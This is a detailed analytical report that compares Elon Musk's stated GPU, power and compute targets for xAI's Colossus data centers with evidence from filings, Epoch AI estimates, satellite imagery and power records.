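# Elon Musk's computing targets for xAI's Colossus data centers, compared with the GPUs deployed

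## What did Musk promise, and how can a chip count be checked?

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that develops the chatbot Grok. It has two data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory, and the larger Colossus 2 lies on the border between Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi. xAI took over Musk's social network X in March 2025. Musk's rocket company SpaceX then took over xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for SpaceX's sale of shares to the public. xAI has since changed its name twice, to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceX Super Intelligence, but the old name is the clearest one for the whole period.

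Musk has set three main targets for xAI's stock of graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most of the calculation in training and running AI models. The first, in 2024, was a Memphis cluster of 100,000 H100s, then Nvidia's main AI chip; SpaceX says the build took 122 days. The second was a plan for more than a million GPUs in Memphis, which the hardware news site TweakTown described as a tenfold expansion. The third came on July 22, 2025, when Musk wrote in a post, which the news site LatestLY reproduced, that xAI's goal was to have 50 million units of "H100 equivalent-AI compute" online within five years.

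### What a GPU count can mean

On the same day, Musk also wrote that "230k GPUs, including 30k GB200s, are operational for training Grok" at Colossus 1. (The GB200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's generation, Hopper.) This wording is fairly precise by industry standards, since "we have 230,000 GPUs" would leave open whether the chips were running yet.

Chips ordered for one company can end up at another. In December 2023 Musk had Nvidia send 12,000 H100s meant for his car company Tesla to X instead, so a count of Tesla's orders would have put those chips in the wrong company. After delivery, technicians have to mount the chips in racks and connect the cables and cooling. An installed chip can still sit unused for lack of electricity. It is online in the strict sense only when it has power and can do work.

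For a large training job, the chips must also work together. The job splits the calculations for a single model across many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the network and software have to work reliably across all of them at once. Colossus 1 began as four halls of 25,000 GPUs each, according to notes by the supercomputing researcher Glenn Lockwood. If each hall ran separate jobs, the site would have 100,000 working GPUs but not a 100,000-GPU training cluster.

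The last two stages can differ by a lot. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated timeline from a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists 200,000 GPUs as online on February 17, 2025. Around that date, xAI reported running jobs on "150K+" of them. Both figures can be right because a GPU can be online without running a job.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

Chips also differ in speed, which is why Musk's 50 million is in H100-equivalents. He didn't define the unit in his post. The most explicit public definition is in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most leading training runs use:

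H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 quadrillion

The divisor is the H100's peak speed, 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second). Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, which requires "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI halves Nvidia's figure because most training doesn't use the shortcut.

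Colossus 1 in July 2025 makes a good worked example. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put its contents at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s plus about 30,000 GB200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so each of the 200,000 Hopper chips counts as one. For the GB200 the multiple is about 2.53, which follows from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, where 110,000 of them come to 278,000 H100-equivalents. The sum is then:

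200,000 × 1 + 30,000 × 2.53 ≈ 276,000 H100-equivalents

So the same building holds 230,000 GPUs, or 276,000 when counted in H100-equivalents. The GB200s are 13% of the chips but provide more than a quarter of the computing power. The gap between the two counts widens as the share of newer chips grows. About 400,000 GB200s would make a million H100-equivalents, so reporting them as a million H100s would more than double the chip count.

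The name GB200 can make a chip count ambiguous. Strictly, it refers to a "superchip" that contains two GPUs, but in Epoch AI's experience, industry sources who give such numbers usually mean single GPUs. Epoch checks each case against other sources, and its total of 276,000 H100-equivalents counts Musk's 30,000 GB200s as single GPUs. If they were superchips, Colossus 1 would have had 260,000 GPUs, or about 352,000 H100-equivalents.

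The unit is also limited because it measures data-sheet speed, which real jobs only partly reach, and leaves out memory and networking. The number of H100s a newer chip counts as also depends on the number format. Blackwell chips would count as even more H100s on 4-bit numbers, which they handle natively and the H100 does not. Musk's post does not rule out choosing a more favorable format to reach 50 million sooner.

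### Why electricity and cooling set a ceiling

Power figures have the same problem as chip counts. IT power is the electricity the computers use. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Epoch AI estimates that these add 20–50% across the sites it tracks.

SpaceX's filing lists about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts (MW) of "compute power" for the first cluster at Colossus 2, but its glossary doesn't define that term. Epoch AI interprets it as the power of the GPU servers alone, and adds 14% for the other computing equipment to get 239 MW of IT power. Multiplying that by 1.4, Epoch AI's default for companies other than giant cloud operators such as Google and Amazon, gives about 335 MW for the whole facility. The same cluster can therefore be described as 210, 239 or 335 MW, depending on what is included. All three figures are capacities, and average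 consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so a lower meter reading wouldn't disprove any of them.

Each Hopper chip at Colossus 1 needs about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, and nearly all of that turns into heat. If a site lacks the electricity or cooling for another thousand chips, those chips have to stay off or the whole site has to run slower. Power and cooling capacity therefore limit how many GPUs can run at full speed. The actual number may be lower, because a company can install chillers months before the chips arrive.

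A September 2025 satellite image of Colossus 1 showed that xAI had removed some of its air-cooled chillers while adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI cut its estimate from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000, though its timeline doesn't record any chips leaving the building. It restored the higher figure for November 7 because a third substation was due to power the building that fall. Construction was still visible there on October 19, so the November date is based more on the schedule than on direct observation.

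In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, and published figures of its own. The site now goes by at least five numbers, and they are roughly compatible:

| Figure for Colossus 1 | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 230,000 | GPUs of all types | Musk, July 2025 |
| over 220,000 | GPUs of all types | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| 276,000 | H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
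| 340 MW | IT power | Epoch AI |
| more than 300 MW | Presumably IT power | Anthropic, May 2026 |

### Which evidence deserves most weight

The SpaceX filing is the best single source for the number of chips. US law makes a company liable to investors for material misstatements in such a document, but not for an ordinary boast. SpaceX gives chip counts, megawatts and building times for three clusters. But the regulator does not vouch for the filing's accuracy, and SpaceX gives no start or end dates for the building times (122, 91 and 64 days) and never defines "online". SpaceX also left out a construction cost for Colossus 2 that had appeared in an earlier draft, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

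Satellite images are much worse for counting chips because they can't show what is inside a building, but they provide evidence that doesn't come from the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from the United Arab Emirates. The builder Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a data center were complete, but images suggest that the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. Images are good for catching that kind of error but poor for showing how a finished building is being used.

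Utility and permit records are about as good as images as evidence, and they work best together. The Memphis utility estimated in 2024 that Colossus 1 would draw up to 150 MW, as Fortune (2024) reported. In May 2025 the utility said it was supplying 150 MW and that xAI had asked for 150 MW more. But by Epoch AI's figures, the 200,000 GPUs then on site needed 278 MW for the computers alone. Gas turbines on the site could make up the difference, so a GPU estimate based only on the grid connection would have been far too low. The turbine permits would also have been misleading. The Federation of American Scientists reports that aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 turbines, while xAI had permission to install 15. A permit shows what a company is allowed to install, which may be more or less than what is on site.

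Musk's own posts rank lower, even though he is in a position to know. They are prompt and often exact, and for some dates no other chip count exists. But nobody audits them, he has investors and rivals to impress, and words like "operational" can cover several stages. Unnamed people quoted in the press rank last, because readers can't judge what they saw or why they talked. They are still useful on whether all the chips worked together on one job, which only insiders can observe.

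### How Epoch AI gets from a photograph to a number

Most outside estimates of xAI's computing power lead back to Epoch AI, so its method needs a closer look. Analysts identify the cooling equipment in an image and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts fans and dimensions into cooling capacity. Two further steps lead to chips:

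IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead accounts for heat that doesn't come from computers. The server and IT overheads account for the processors, memory and network gear around the GPUs. The chip type has to come from another source, and a wrong guess makes the whole count inaccurate.

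Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 340 MW from cooling alone would therefore be compatible with about 240 to 480 MW, or about 165,000 to 320,000 GPUs at Colossus 1's mix of chips. Such an estimate could rule out a claim of half a million GPUs there, but it could not distinguish 200,000 from 230,000. The error range may also be slightly too narrow, because Epoch AI tuned the model on some of the same reference data that it used to measure the errors. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

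A bigger problem for checking Musk's claims is that Epoch AI relies partly on his statements. Its sources for Colossus 1 include his breakdown of the GPUs, and its entry for February 2025 uses the date he gave. Its power figures double exactly, from 139 MW for 100,000 H100-equivalents to 278 MW for 200,000, which suggests that Epoch AI calculated power from the chip count. That method is sound when the count is reliable, and Epoch AI considers it more trustworthy than the cooling model. But the 276,000 figure cannot confirm Musk's 230,000, because it is largely the same claim in another unit.

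The first chip count for Colossus 2 comes from SpaceX's filing, and Musk's posts support the timing. Images provide separate evidence. In September 2025 they showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and Epoch AI judged the filing's figures consistent with the cooling it saw in October. Two other apparent confirmations are weaker evidence because they are connected to Epoch AI's own work. Epoch AI's data on how many chips xAI owns derive from its analysis of these same sites, and the Federation of American Scientists' analyst had worked on Epoch AI's satellite annotations. Epoch AI's dates also tend to be early, because images and filings arrive at intervals and Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point when it expects the site to have reached it.

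### Forecasts and statements about the present

Musk's posts of July 22, 2025 contain one claim about the present and two forecasts, which need different tests. The claim that "230k GPUs ... are operational" has to be checked against the GPUs running that day, so chips that xAI switched on in August don't count. In the same post he wrote that the first batch of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s, a later Blackwell model, would start going online at Colossus 2 "in a few weeks". This forecast has a loose deadline and covers only the start of a first batch, so he did not promise all 550,000 by September. The other forecast, 50 million H100-equivalents, is due by July 22, 2030. Until then, the evidence can show only whether xAI is on pace.

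This report judges a forecast by whether it came true by its target date, and a statement about the present by whether it was true on the day Musk made it. Some cases will stay open, because an estimate with a 1.4-fold margin of error is too imprecise to show whether a chip count fell 10% short.

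## Were 100,000 GPUs running after 122 days?

In spring 2024, Musk told investors that xAI would build a supercomputer with up to 100,000 H100s by fall 2025, making it at least four times the size of the largest GPU clusters at the time. The technology news site The Information reported on the presentation, and Shilov summarized its report in *Elon Musk's xAI plans to build 'Gigafactory of Compute' by fall 2025*.

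Musk soon brought the date forward. On June 2, 2024, he wrote that the cluster would be online "in a few months". The trade site SDxCentral called this a dramatic speed-up but recalled his history of missed deadlines. On September 2, he announced that xAI had "brought our Colossus 100k H100 training cluster online" over the weekend (post reproduced in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*). He added, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days."

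xAI beat the fall 2025 target easily. The whole cluster was probably working by the end of September 2024, about a year early. The doubts are about Musk's narrower claim, and they concern both the 122 days and the word "online".

### Where the 122 days start and end

Counting back 122 days from Sunday, September 1, gives May 2, which fits the May 2024 groundbreaking date in xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to April 24, when a new road appeared on the site, which would make the total 130 days. The eight-day difference is minor, and xAI may not have counted the road. The site was publicly announced in June, after work had begun, although Hetzner wrote that xAI had selected it only that month.

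xAI also started with a building. The Electrolux factory had closed in 2020, so the 122 days cover converting an empty shell and filling it with computers. xAI contrasts its four months with the 24 months that others had told it to expect, but that estimate seems to have been for a new data center.

Some writers end the count on July 22, 2024, when Musk announced that training had begun at about 4:20 that morning. That is only 81 days after May 2, but much of the cluster could not have been running yet.

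Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the podcast interview covered by HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* that it took 19 days to get to training "from the moment that we decided to go". NVIDIA (2024) defined the 19 days more narrowly, as the time from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. If training began on July 22, the first rack arrived around July 3, and xAI needed almost six more weeks after training began to reach Musk's September date. The 19 days are therefore the part of the 122 in which xAI got its first racks working, and don't measure how long it took to install 100,000 GPUs.

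### What was running in September 2024

Musk had already used the number 100,000 on July 22, when he described "100k liquid-cooled H100s on a single RDMA fabric" in a post. An RDMA fabric is a network that lets machines read each other's memory directly. Tom's Hardware (2024) took the post to mean that all 100,000 GPUs were training.

The site didn't have the electricity for that. Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, at first thought that the grid link could power only about 4,000 GPUs. He then spotted 14 mobile generators in satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center* gives his arithmetic:

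14 generators × 2.5 MW + 8 MW from the grid = 43 MW

Patel estimated that 100,000 GPUs would need about 155 MW. At that rate, 43 MW would run about 28,000 GPUs, or roughly 32,000 if their power were limited. Data Center Dynamics reported the 32,000 estimate and said the rest were due by the fourth quarter. The 100,000 in Musk's July post was the planned size of the cluster.

Reporters therefore had reason to check the September post, and their sources disagreed with it:

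| Date | GPUs at work | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2024 | about 32,000 | SemiAnalysis, from the power supply |
| August 11, 2024 | 25,000 | Epoch AI |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 | Musk; also Epoch AI |
| Early September 2024 | fewer than 50,000 | Two unnamed people, in The Information |
| Late September 2024 | 100,000 at the same time | Unnamed people, in Semafor |

The Information's two sources had direct knowledge of xAI's chip order and the site's power capacity. They believed fewer than half the chips were operating, largely because of constraints on power or networking gear. A few weeks later, people with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that xAI had that week brought all 100,000 chips online at the same time.

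Both reports are consistent with less than half the cluster working at the start of the month and all of it working by the end. Musk's post is compatible with them only if "online" means that the chips were in place and the cluster had started work. In December 2024, xAI (2024) stated unambiguously that Colossus "was fully operational in 122 days", which contradicts The Information's sources.

Epoch AI's figure for September 2 can't confirm that 100,000 GPUs were running after 122 days, because its date is that of Musk's post. Taken literally, Epoch AI's two entries mean that 75,000 GPUs entered service in 22 days, or about 53 racks a day at 64 GPUs per rack.

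The power supply is a more independent check. On August 26, a week before Musk's post, a Memphis coalition complained to the Shelby County Health Department (SCHD) about xAI's gas turbines. Its *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) counted nearly 20 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 100 MW, and noted three more that did not seem to be running yet. The nearly 20 turbines and 8 MW from the grid could power about 70,000 GPUs at Patel's rate. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company, had also offered 50 MW from August if xAI signed a deal. That would have been enough to run almost the whole cluster. So a lack of generating capacity alone doesn't explain why fewer than half the chips would be working, and the network may have been the bigger obstacle.

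Semafor's unnamed sources are somewhat credible because they described a record-breaking achievement by xAI but still placed it several weeks after Musk's date. Most likely, a large part of the cluster was working on September 1, and all 100,000 GPUs first ran together in late September, about 145 days after May 2. If "online" strictly means that all the GPUs were running together, Musk's claim was probably three or four weeks premature.

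Later evidence supports the full count. On October 28 Nvidia described the 100,000-GPU system as training a large Grok model. It said the network was running at 95% of its theoretical data throughput, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, toured the building and found all four halls of 25,000 GPUs "up and running". He couldn't open a server because they were running training jobs. Neither source is neutral, since Nvidia sold the chips and the server maker Supermicro sponsored Kennedy's article, but no later evidence contradicts them.

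### The steps to 200,000 and 230,000

In the same September post, Musk wrote that Colossus would "double in size to 200k (50k H200s) in a few months". Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 17, 2025, five and a half months later, which is longer than "a few months" suggests. The mix of chips matched his description, with 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s.

On December 12, 2024, the Daily Memphian (2024) referred to xAI's "current 200,000" chips, but the cluster had not yet doubled to that size. KSL's *Musk's xAI plans massive expansion of AI supercomputer in Memphis* had put the number at 100,000 about a week earlier, and xAI said on December 23 that it would double the cluster "soon".

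When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it said that doubling the cluster to 200,000 GPUs had taken 92 days, Teslarati reported. But xAI's own timeline puts the end of the doubling 276 days after groundbreaking and 154 days after the first announcement, which leaves a gap of 62 days between the first 122 days and the 92. If the groundbreaking was on May 2, the 92 days ran from about November 2 to February 2. Yet Nvidia wrote on October 28 that xAI was already "in the process of doubling" the cluster, so the 92 days may cover only the installation of the new hardware.

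xAI is also inconsistent about the size of the result. On a single page it gives both 200,000 and 180,000 as the number of H100s in one interconnected cluster, and neither figure matches the 150,000 H100s in Epoch AI's breakdown.

Musk announced the next milestone, 230,000 GPUs, on July 22, 2025. Anthropic's later count of more than 220,000 makes the total credible but doesn't confirm the date.

Musk missed a more ambitious forecast by a wide margin. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to purchase 300,000 Blackwell B200 Nvidia AI GPUs* reproduces his June 2024 post, which said the next big step "would probably be ~300k B200s" in summer 2025. In July 2025, xAI had 30,000 GB200s, which contain the B200 GPU, in operation, a tenth of the number he had forecast. More were on the way at Colossus 2, but according to Epoch AI, none of that site's first 110,000 GB200s came online before October. Even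 with them, xAI would have had less than half of the 300,000.

### Was it the most powerful in the world?

In July 2024, Musk called Colossus the most powerful AI training cluster in the world, and in September he called it the most powerful training system. Epoch AI's table of the largest AI sites, measured in H100-equivalents, begins on August 11, 2024. On that date, a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest with 80,000, and Colossus had 25,000. The July claim was therefore almost certainly false for the chips then running.

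Colossus takes the lead in the table on September 2, with 100,000, but this again relies on Musk's date. If The Information's sources were right, Google stayed ahead for a few more weeks. The margin is also small compared with the error in Epoch AI's estimates, and the table covers only the sites that Epoch AI tracks. Musk's best defense is that he was talking about a training system. Google's chips may not have worked together on one job, and The Information wrote that no other company had linked 100,000 GPUs.

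The claim is well supported from late September 2024. Colossus held the record until June 23, 2025, when an Amazon site built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 H100-equivalents. xAI added GPUs in July 2025 that brought Colossus 1 to 276,000, too few to regain the record.

### How xAI powered the site

The old factory's grid connection of about 8 MW could run only about 5,000 GPUs. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports in its profile *Colossus 1 & 2* that utilities had told Musk's team more power would take years. xAI rented mobile gas generators instead, and the first ones arrived in June 2024. The Information later reported that employees of a competing data center company had flown over the site to photograph it and had noted the generators.

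Gas turbines were the main source of power for the project's first phase until a new substation began supplying 150 MW from the grid. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the connection on May 1, 2025, in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. xAI would remove some of the turbines, but about half of those running were to stay for the second phase until another substation was ready that fall.

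That substation was probably late, since construction was still visible in October. Epoch AI first saw cables connecting it to the building in an image from February 11, 2026. Cleanview now puts the grid supply at 300 MW. In May 2026, Cleanview counted 12 remaining turbines with a combined capacity of about 198 MW, which gives the site a total of roughly 500 MW.

xAI also installed Tesla's Megapack batteries, which solve a different problem. During training, thousands of GPUs finish a calculation, exchange results and start again almost in unison, so their power use jumps and drops within milliseconds. Kennedy reported that these swings strained the power supply until xAI put batteries in between to absorb them.

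### Turbines without permits

xAI had not applied for an air permit when the coalition wrote its letter in August 2024. It applied the following winter, about six months after it had started the turbines, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. By then the fleet was growing. Aerial photographs described in Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines* showed around 35 units in spring 2025, nearly twice the earlier number. Their combined capacity was 422 MW. On July 2, 2025 the county issued a permit for 15.

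The legal dispute was over whether "temporary" turbines needed a permit. Local officials relied on an exemption for equipment that stays in one place for no more than 364 days. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Patrick Anderson, a lawyer for the opponents, replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* also describes the county's position as contrary to longstanding federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy. In January 2026 the EPA announced that large gas turbines need permits even for temporary use, which supports the opponents' reading.

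Opponents' health objections centered on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The coalition calculated in 2024 that the turbines could emit about 130 tons a year, which would make them the county's ninth-largest source. Opponents estimated 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year for the larger 2025 fleet. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), a nonprofit that represented the civil rights group NAACP against xAI, pointed out that the Memphis area already failed national smog standards and that South Memphis had elevated asthma rates and cancer risks four times the national average. The asthma and cancer figures indicate how vulnerable the neighborhoods are but don't measure harm from the turbines.

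xAI responded that it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously. The Health Department said that the company had met all applicable rules, and that the 15 permitted turbines would have catalytic systems to cut nitrogen oxides, as the Tri-State Defender reported. The Greater Memphis Chamber defended them as an emergency backup. The opponents were not satisfied, and on July 16, 2025 they appealed against the permit, as the NAACP (2025) announced.

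There is no sign that permitting delayed the GPUs. Both the first 100,000 and the second 100,000 were online before the county had issued any permit for the turbines. The county took roughly half a year to process the application it received in winter. If xAI had waited for a permit from May 2024, the same delay would have kept the turbines off until about November. xAI later used the same approach of not waiting for a permit on a larger scale in Southaven. The recorded limits at Colossus 1 were the network in September 2024 and, a year later, the change of cooling equipment and the wait for the last substation.

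## When did xAI reach a gigawatt and a million GPUs?

Colossus 1 stopped growing at about 230,000 GPUs, so Musk's larger targets depended on Colossus 2. He and xAI used a gigawatt, a million H100-equivalents and a million GPUs as milestones. The first two are nearly the same. By Epoch AI's figures, each Blackwell GPU at Colossus 2 needs about 2.15 kilowatts of IT power, so a gigawatt runs about 465,000 of them, or nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A million Blackwell GPUs need more than two gigawatts.

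xAI passed a million H100-equivalents across both sites in spring 2026, and Colossus 2 reached roughly a gigawatt in June. In both cases the company had announced the milestone months earlier. There was no good evidence by early December 2026 that xAI had a million GPUs running.

### The deadlines

The million-GPU plan became public in early December 2024, when Colossus had 100,000 GPUs. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) gives xAI's target date as 2026, which, read generously, means the end of that year.

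Musk set a much tighter deadline on May 20, 2025. In an interview, he said xAI was planning a million-GPU, gigawatt-size facility outside Memphis that would be complete in six to nine months, according to CNBC's *Elon Musk says xAI expects to keep buying GPUs from Nvidia* (2025). That put the deadline between late November 2025 and late February 2026. A gigawatt would have been too little for a million Blackwell GPUs, so he may have meant it as a first stage. He missed the deadline on either measure. Epoch AI's last entry before the deadline has 110,000 GPUs and 239 MW at Colossus 2, about a ninth of the million GPUs and a quarter of the gigawatt.

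On July 22, 2025, Musk made a more modest forecast that the first of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s would start going online "in a few weeks". Epoch AI found no chips running on September 8, almost seven weeks later. The gas turbines meant to power them were in place but not fully connected. By October 19 the turbines looked connected, and Epoch AI counts the first 110,000 GPUs as online from that date. The first GPUs therefore came online between seven and thirteen weeks after the forecast, a small miss for this project.

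### What was running at Colossus 2

The table combines Epoch AI's dated entries with the total it published on November 30, 2026. The last GPU count is converted from H100-equivalents, and its date is when Epoch AI published the total, so the chips may have come online earlier.

| Date | GPUs online | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | none | none | none |
| October 19, 2025 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
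| January 13, 2026 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | 440,000 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| November 30, 2026 | about 580,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |

The chip counts for October and April come from SpaceX, and Epoch AI used images to date them. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of compute power and a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW.

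The June entry is less certain. On June 1, SpaceX said it still expected to bring the next 220,000 GB300s online, with over 400 MW. Epoch AI counted them as running two weeks later because the site seemed to have enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and generation for about 900 MW. Both figures are slightly below the 946 MW in Epoch AI's table. If they are right, xAI could not have run all 440,000 GPUs at full power in June.

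SpaceX's building times are hard to reconcile with these dates. It says the first cluster took 91 days, but Epoch AI saw land clearing begin on February 28, 2025, 233 days before October 19. Counting back 91 days from October 19 gives a start of about July 20, so SpaceX's figure probably covers the installation of the computers and little of the site work. As at Colossus 1, xAI started with an existing building, a warehouse of about a million square feet that, according to Cleanview, dates from 2023.

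The second cluster took 64 days, "following the initial cluster". A start around February 1 and a finish in early April fits the images better than a start on October 19 and a finish by December 22. The earlier dates would support Musk's January announcement, but the cooling capacity that Epoch AI found that month was too small for both clusters.

### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

On January 17, 2026, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operational. He added, "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world. Upgrades to 1.5GW in April." Some outlets reported this as fact, including Teslarati in *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online*.

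Epoch AI disagreed publicly two days later, in a post reproduced in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). Epoch AI wrote that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter, when chillers and fans can release more heat into the cold outside air. It put the cooling capacity at about 350 MW and expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

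At 2.15 kilowatts per GPU, 350 MW of cooling is enough for about 160,000 GPUs. That is more than the 110,000 Epoch AI believes were running, but less than a third of 550,000. Even if the 350 MW estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the site was still below half a gigawatt.

Estimating from the power supply gives almost the same number. Cleanview counted 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW at the Mississippi plant in late 2025, and Colossus 2 had no grid power. After the usual allowance for cooling and losses, 495 MW can support about 350 MW of computers. The turbine count is a useful check because an analyst who misjudged the chillers would not necessarily misjudge the turbines.

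Musk's gigawatt claim for Colossus 2 would still be wrong if he meant total facility power, because the site had only 495 MW of generation. Even with Colossus 1 included, the two sites had about 580 MW of IT power, or roughly 810 MW with cooling and other overhead. Their combined power supply may have been close to a gigawatt, because Colossus 1 had around 500 MW of its own by May 2026, but Musk's post was about Colossus 2.

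The best defense of Musk's claim is that he was giving the planned size of a cluster whose first part was running. The full 550,000 GPUs would need slightly more than a gigawatt at the per-chip figures in SpaceX's filing. He had done the same in July 2024, when he described the first Colossus as "100k" H100s while about 32,000 could run. But this reading fits poorly with the rest of the post, because an "upgrade" to 1.5 GW suggests that the first gigawatt already exists.

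SpaceX's own figures are also evidence against the claim. The company reports "Nameplate Compute Draw", the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the full power draw of each. It leaves out cooling and other overhead, and SpaceX notes that it doesn't represent actual consumption. On March 31, 2026, ten weeks after Musk's post, it was 1.0 GW for both sites combined. More than 300 MW of that was at Colossus 1, so Colossus 2 had at most about 0.7 GW of installed chips.

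Epoch AI puts the total for the two sites a week later at 830 MW. The gap could come from estimation error or from chips that xAI had installed but not yet switched on, which SpaceX's measure includes. Elsewhere in the filing, SpaceX calls xAI the first company to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but doesn't explain how chips at two separate sites would form one cluster.

Colossus 2 came within about 5% of a gigawatt of IT power in mid-June, a difference far smaller than Epoch AI's margin of error. Including cooling and other overhead, the facility's capacity was about 1.3 GW. So Musk's claim was about five months early, and Epoch AI's forecast of May was close.

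The upgrade to 1.5 GW did not happen in April either, when the site had 490 MW of IT power, or just under 700 MW in total. Total power probably passed 1.5 GW between June and November, but IT power was still below that level on November 30.

It isn't clear whether Colossus 2 was the first data center to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, lists Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which moved it into first place. Musk could still be right that Colossus 2 was first if the added chips had been running since before New Carlisle passed a gigawatt. Colossus 2 has a much clearer lead in computing power, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000 for the second-largest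 site, OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, Texas.

### A million H100-equivalents

Eleven days before Musk's post, xAI (2026) announced a $20 billion funding round and said it had ended 2025 with "over one million H100 GPU equivalents" at its two Colossus sites. Epoch AI's figures for the end of that year are 276,000 for Colossus 1 and 278,000 for Colossus 2, a total of 554,000, which is little more than half of xAI's number.

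The shortfall is too large to be explained by a delay of a few weeks. For the statement to be true, Colossus 2 would have needed about 286,000 GB200s, but SpaceX later listed only 220,000 GPUs in its first two clusters together. Even if all 220,000 had been in the building by New Year's Eve, with half of them switched off, the total would have been about 832,000.

xAI did not say how it calculated the figure. A comparison based on 4-bit numbers would favor Blackwell chips and raise the total considerably, and chips on order would raise it further. Neither is what an investor would normally understand by "ending the year with". On Epoch AI's definition, the two sites had 832,000 H100-equivalents in early April 2026 and 1,388,000 in mid-June, so xAI crossed the million somewhere in between.

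### A million GPUs

The number of actual chips was much lower. In mid-June 2026, when xAI had well over a million H100-equivalents, it had about 670,000 GPUs.

On September 25, Musk gave his most detailed account yet. Wallstreetcn reports that he put Colossus 2 at 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. That completed the 550,000 he had announced fourteen months earlier, although he had never set a date for the whole batch. With the 230,000 at Colossus 1, xAI had 780,000 GPUs by his count. He then forecast three more batches of GB300s:

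| Batch | Musk's date | GPUs at both sites afterward | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220,000 | the following week | 1,000,000 | At most a small part in Epoch AI's estimate |
| 220,000 | November | 1,220,000 | No outside confirmation |
| 220,000 | end of December, if all went well | 1,440,000 | Not yet due |

The headline of *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) gives the same final total of 1.44 million. On Musk's schedule, xAI would have reached a million GPUs around the beginning of October.

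Epoch AI's estimate for November 30 is equivalent to about 580,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, or 810,000 including Colossus 1. That supports Musk's 550,000 but would include only about 30,000 GPUs from the first new batch. The estimate isn't precise enough to rule out the 770,000 GPUs that Colossus 2 should have had by October, which is within a factor of 1.4 of it. So a million GPUs by early December is possible but unconfirmed.

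*Spam и Gun Range* (2026), from the Russian hardware site ServerNews, lists 330,000 GPUs for Macrohard, the original building at Colossus 2, and 220,000 for Macrohardrr, a converted warehouse in Southaven. Together they account for the 550,000. A third building, Minihard, is to hold another 220,000, so it is presumably where the first of Musk's three batches was going.

Minihard seems to be the building whose roof Epoch AI saw half finished in June 2026. In August, Epoch AI expected the building to be finished in late February 2027, about five months after Musk's date. The two dates don't necessarily conflict, because xAI has opened halls before their buildings were finished, or at least before their cooling was.

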